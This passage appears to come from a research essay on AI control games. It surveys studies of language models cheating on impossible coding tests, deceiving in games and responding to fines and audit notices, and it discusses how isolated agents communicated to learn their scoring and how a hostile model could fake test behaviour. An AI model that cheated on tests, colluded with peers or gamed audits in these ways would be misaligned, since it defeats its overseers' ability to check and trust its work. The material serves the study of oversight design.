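Complying costs less than risking a fine only when the chance of being fined is above 50 per cent for the medium fine and 33 per cent for the large one. With the small fine, complying never costs less. Gemini 3 Flash followed this pattern when the prompt worded the regulation as a command. It complied every time when the prompt didn't mention enforcement, 34 per cent of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large one. When the prompt stated the regulation neutrally, mentioning the small fine reduced Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93 to 40 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2's from 71 to 20 per cent. But five of the twelve models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, obeyed the command every time, whether or not the prompt mentioned the small fine.

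Stronger enforcement can increase compliance, but weak enforcement can be worse than none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where fining parents for late pickups made late pickups more common because parents treated the fine as a price. In their own experiment, the odds and the fine rose together, so the two effects can't be separated. The company would pay the fine, not the model, so the results don't show whether a penalty to the model itself would deter it.

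News about enforcement had a large effect on compliance. With the neutral wording and weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rate rose from 8 to 92 per cent when the prompt included news that a peer company had been fined.

Two other studies compared coding agents that were told their work would be reviewed with agents that were not. Both used tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so an agent could pass them only by cheating. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) told the agent that an AI reviewer would read the whole session. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) told the agent that a human auditor would review every file change.

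| Model | Study | Cheating without notice | Cheating with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | Ghosh | 37% | 13% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | Ozer and Nti | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Ozer and Nti | 97% | 75% |
| **Kimi K3** | Ozer and Nti | 95% | 43% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | Ozer and Nti | 67% | 63% |
| **Qwen3.7-Plus** | Ozer and Nti | 68% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | Ozer and Nti | 100% | 100% |

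In their planned test, Ozer and Nti pooled results from five models and found no significant effect after correcting for multiple tests. Their results for single models are exploratory, and they added Kimi and Gemini after the planned run.

A plain instruction worked at least as well as the threat of review. Ghosh's review notice cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 to 8 of 60 tasks, while an instruction not to cheat in this way cut it to 1. In Ozer and Nti's study, one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 runs. A model that weighed only its gain against the risk of detection would have no reason to respond to such an instruction. The review notices may therefore work partly by reminding the model what the user wants, which would do little to stop a hostile model.

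Results from studies of punishment are just as mixed. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured deception in a game among language models. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never deceived when punishment was transparent, and did so 2 to 4 per cent of the time when it was anonymous. Qwen deceived about 21 per cent of the time under both conditions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions to a group by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of language models. *Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime fell as the perceived severity of punishment rose, but in that study a language model played human citizens.

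### Can a language model randomise?

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six language models in a two-player game where one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. In theory, raising the matching player's prize for one action should change only how often the opponent chooses each action, because each player randomises to keep the other indifferent. When that prize was eight times the base amount, the models playing the matching side chose the action 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 50. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96 per cent of the time.

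The same theory predicted that, when both sides choose at the same time, a heavier penalty would reduce audits without reducing violations. But if people and models respond mainly to their own payoffs, heavier penalties may reduce violations even when the blue team can't commit.

In many answers, the models worked out the correct odds and then picked a single action anyway. In a separate task, Foster gave the models the probabilities to use. When they reasoned without a random-number tool, they almost always chose the more likely option, even when its probability was only two-thirds. With the tool, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3.

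A blue team that lets a language model choose which tasks to audit should give it a random-number generator. Without one, a model told to audit one task in ten might almost never audit.

Predictability matters less for the untrusted model, because a follower that has the blue team's odds can do equally well without randomising. The forgetful model in the previous section was an exception.

### Agents that share what they learn

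*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examines the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how they were scored. Both findings conflict with common assumptions in control games.

If agents communicate, the blue team can't treat them as separate followers. Agents that share a goal and all their information are in effect one follower that can attack on many tasks, and in such games it matters more whether the follower knows the odds. A hundred such agents that have each seen a hundred audits know as much as one that has seen ten thousand. If six agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of learning the same draw and share what they learn, the chance of a leak is almost 6 per cent.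 In the deterrence game, that is above the 5 per cent at which auditing everything becomes the better policy.

Even limited contact with a peer can change an AI agent's behaviour. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 78 per cent of DeepSeek agents cheated when a peer stayed silent, compared with 98 per cent after a message from a cheating peer and 45 per cent after one from an honest peer. The two Claude models did not cheat in any condition.

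An agent that wants to know how its work is scored is not directly opposed to the blue team, so the game is general-sum. The agent might gain from getting caught if the audit reveals something about the scoring. If that information is worth 5 to the model in the deterrence game, an audited violation lowers its payoff by 4 instead of 9, and the audit rate needed to deter a best-responder doubles to 20 per cent.

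### Plan for the best reply, or for the observed one?

Some designers would keep the best-response assumption because more capable models will probably come closer to it. Foster's results give this some support, since the models could often calculate the equilibrium and a simple tool fixed most of their trouble with randomising. Kim and colleagues similarly defend the observed-policy assumption as a precaution. This precaution is sound in a zero-sum game, because the best odds limit the blue team's expected loss whatever the model does.

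In a general-sum game, however, an attacker who best-responds isn't necessarily the worst case for the defender. The airport police lost more to an attacker who made mistakes than to a perfect one, because they had relied on the attacker choosing A. A blue team that wants a guarantee in such a game needs the maximin strategy, or at least a strategy that keeps some distance from the point where the attacker's best response changes.

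A blue team can instead fit the protocol to observed behaviour and accept that the behaviour may change. Strategies fitted this way did better on average in laboratory experiments, and a blue team can run far more trials on its own model than the police could run on terrorists. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) presents a commitment designed for quantal response as protection against a wrong model of the attacker.

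But the fit may not last. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's tasks and on none of Ozer and Nti's, which came with different instructions. A new model or further training could change the response again, as when Agarwal and colleagues altered a model's behaviour by changing its rewards. A hostile model could also fake its responses during testing, whereas the laboratory players had no reason to mislead anyone.

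It therefore seems reasonable for the blue team to base its odds on fitted behaviour for ordinary rule-breaking, where it can keep measuring and correct its mistakes, and to use maximin odds where a single failure could be disastrous. The deterrence game shows how much this choice can matter.

| Audit rate | Perfect best-responder | Quantal response, λ = 1 | Model with nothing to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
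| **Just over 10%** | 0.1 | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| **57%** | 0.57 | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| **100%** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are the blue team's expected losses. If the model can only be one of the first two kinds, the blue team should audit just over 10 per cent of tasks only if it is about 95 per cent sure that the model best-responds. Otherwise 57 per cent is the better of the two rates. If there is also more than about a 5 per cent chance that the model has nothing to lose, the blue team should audit every task.
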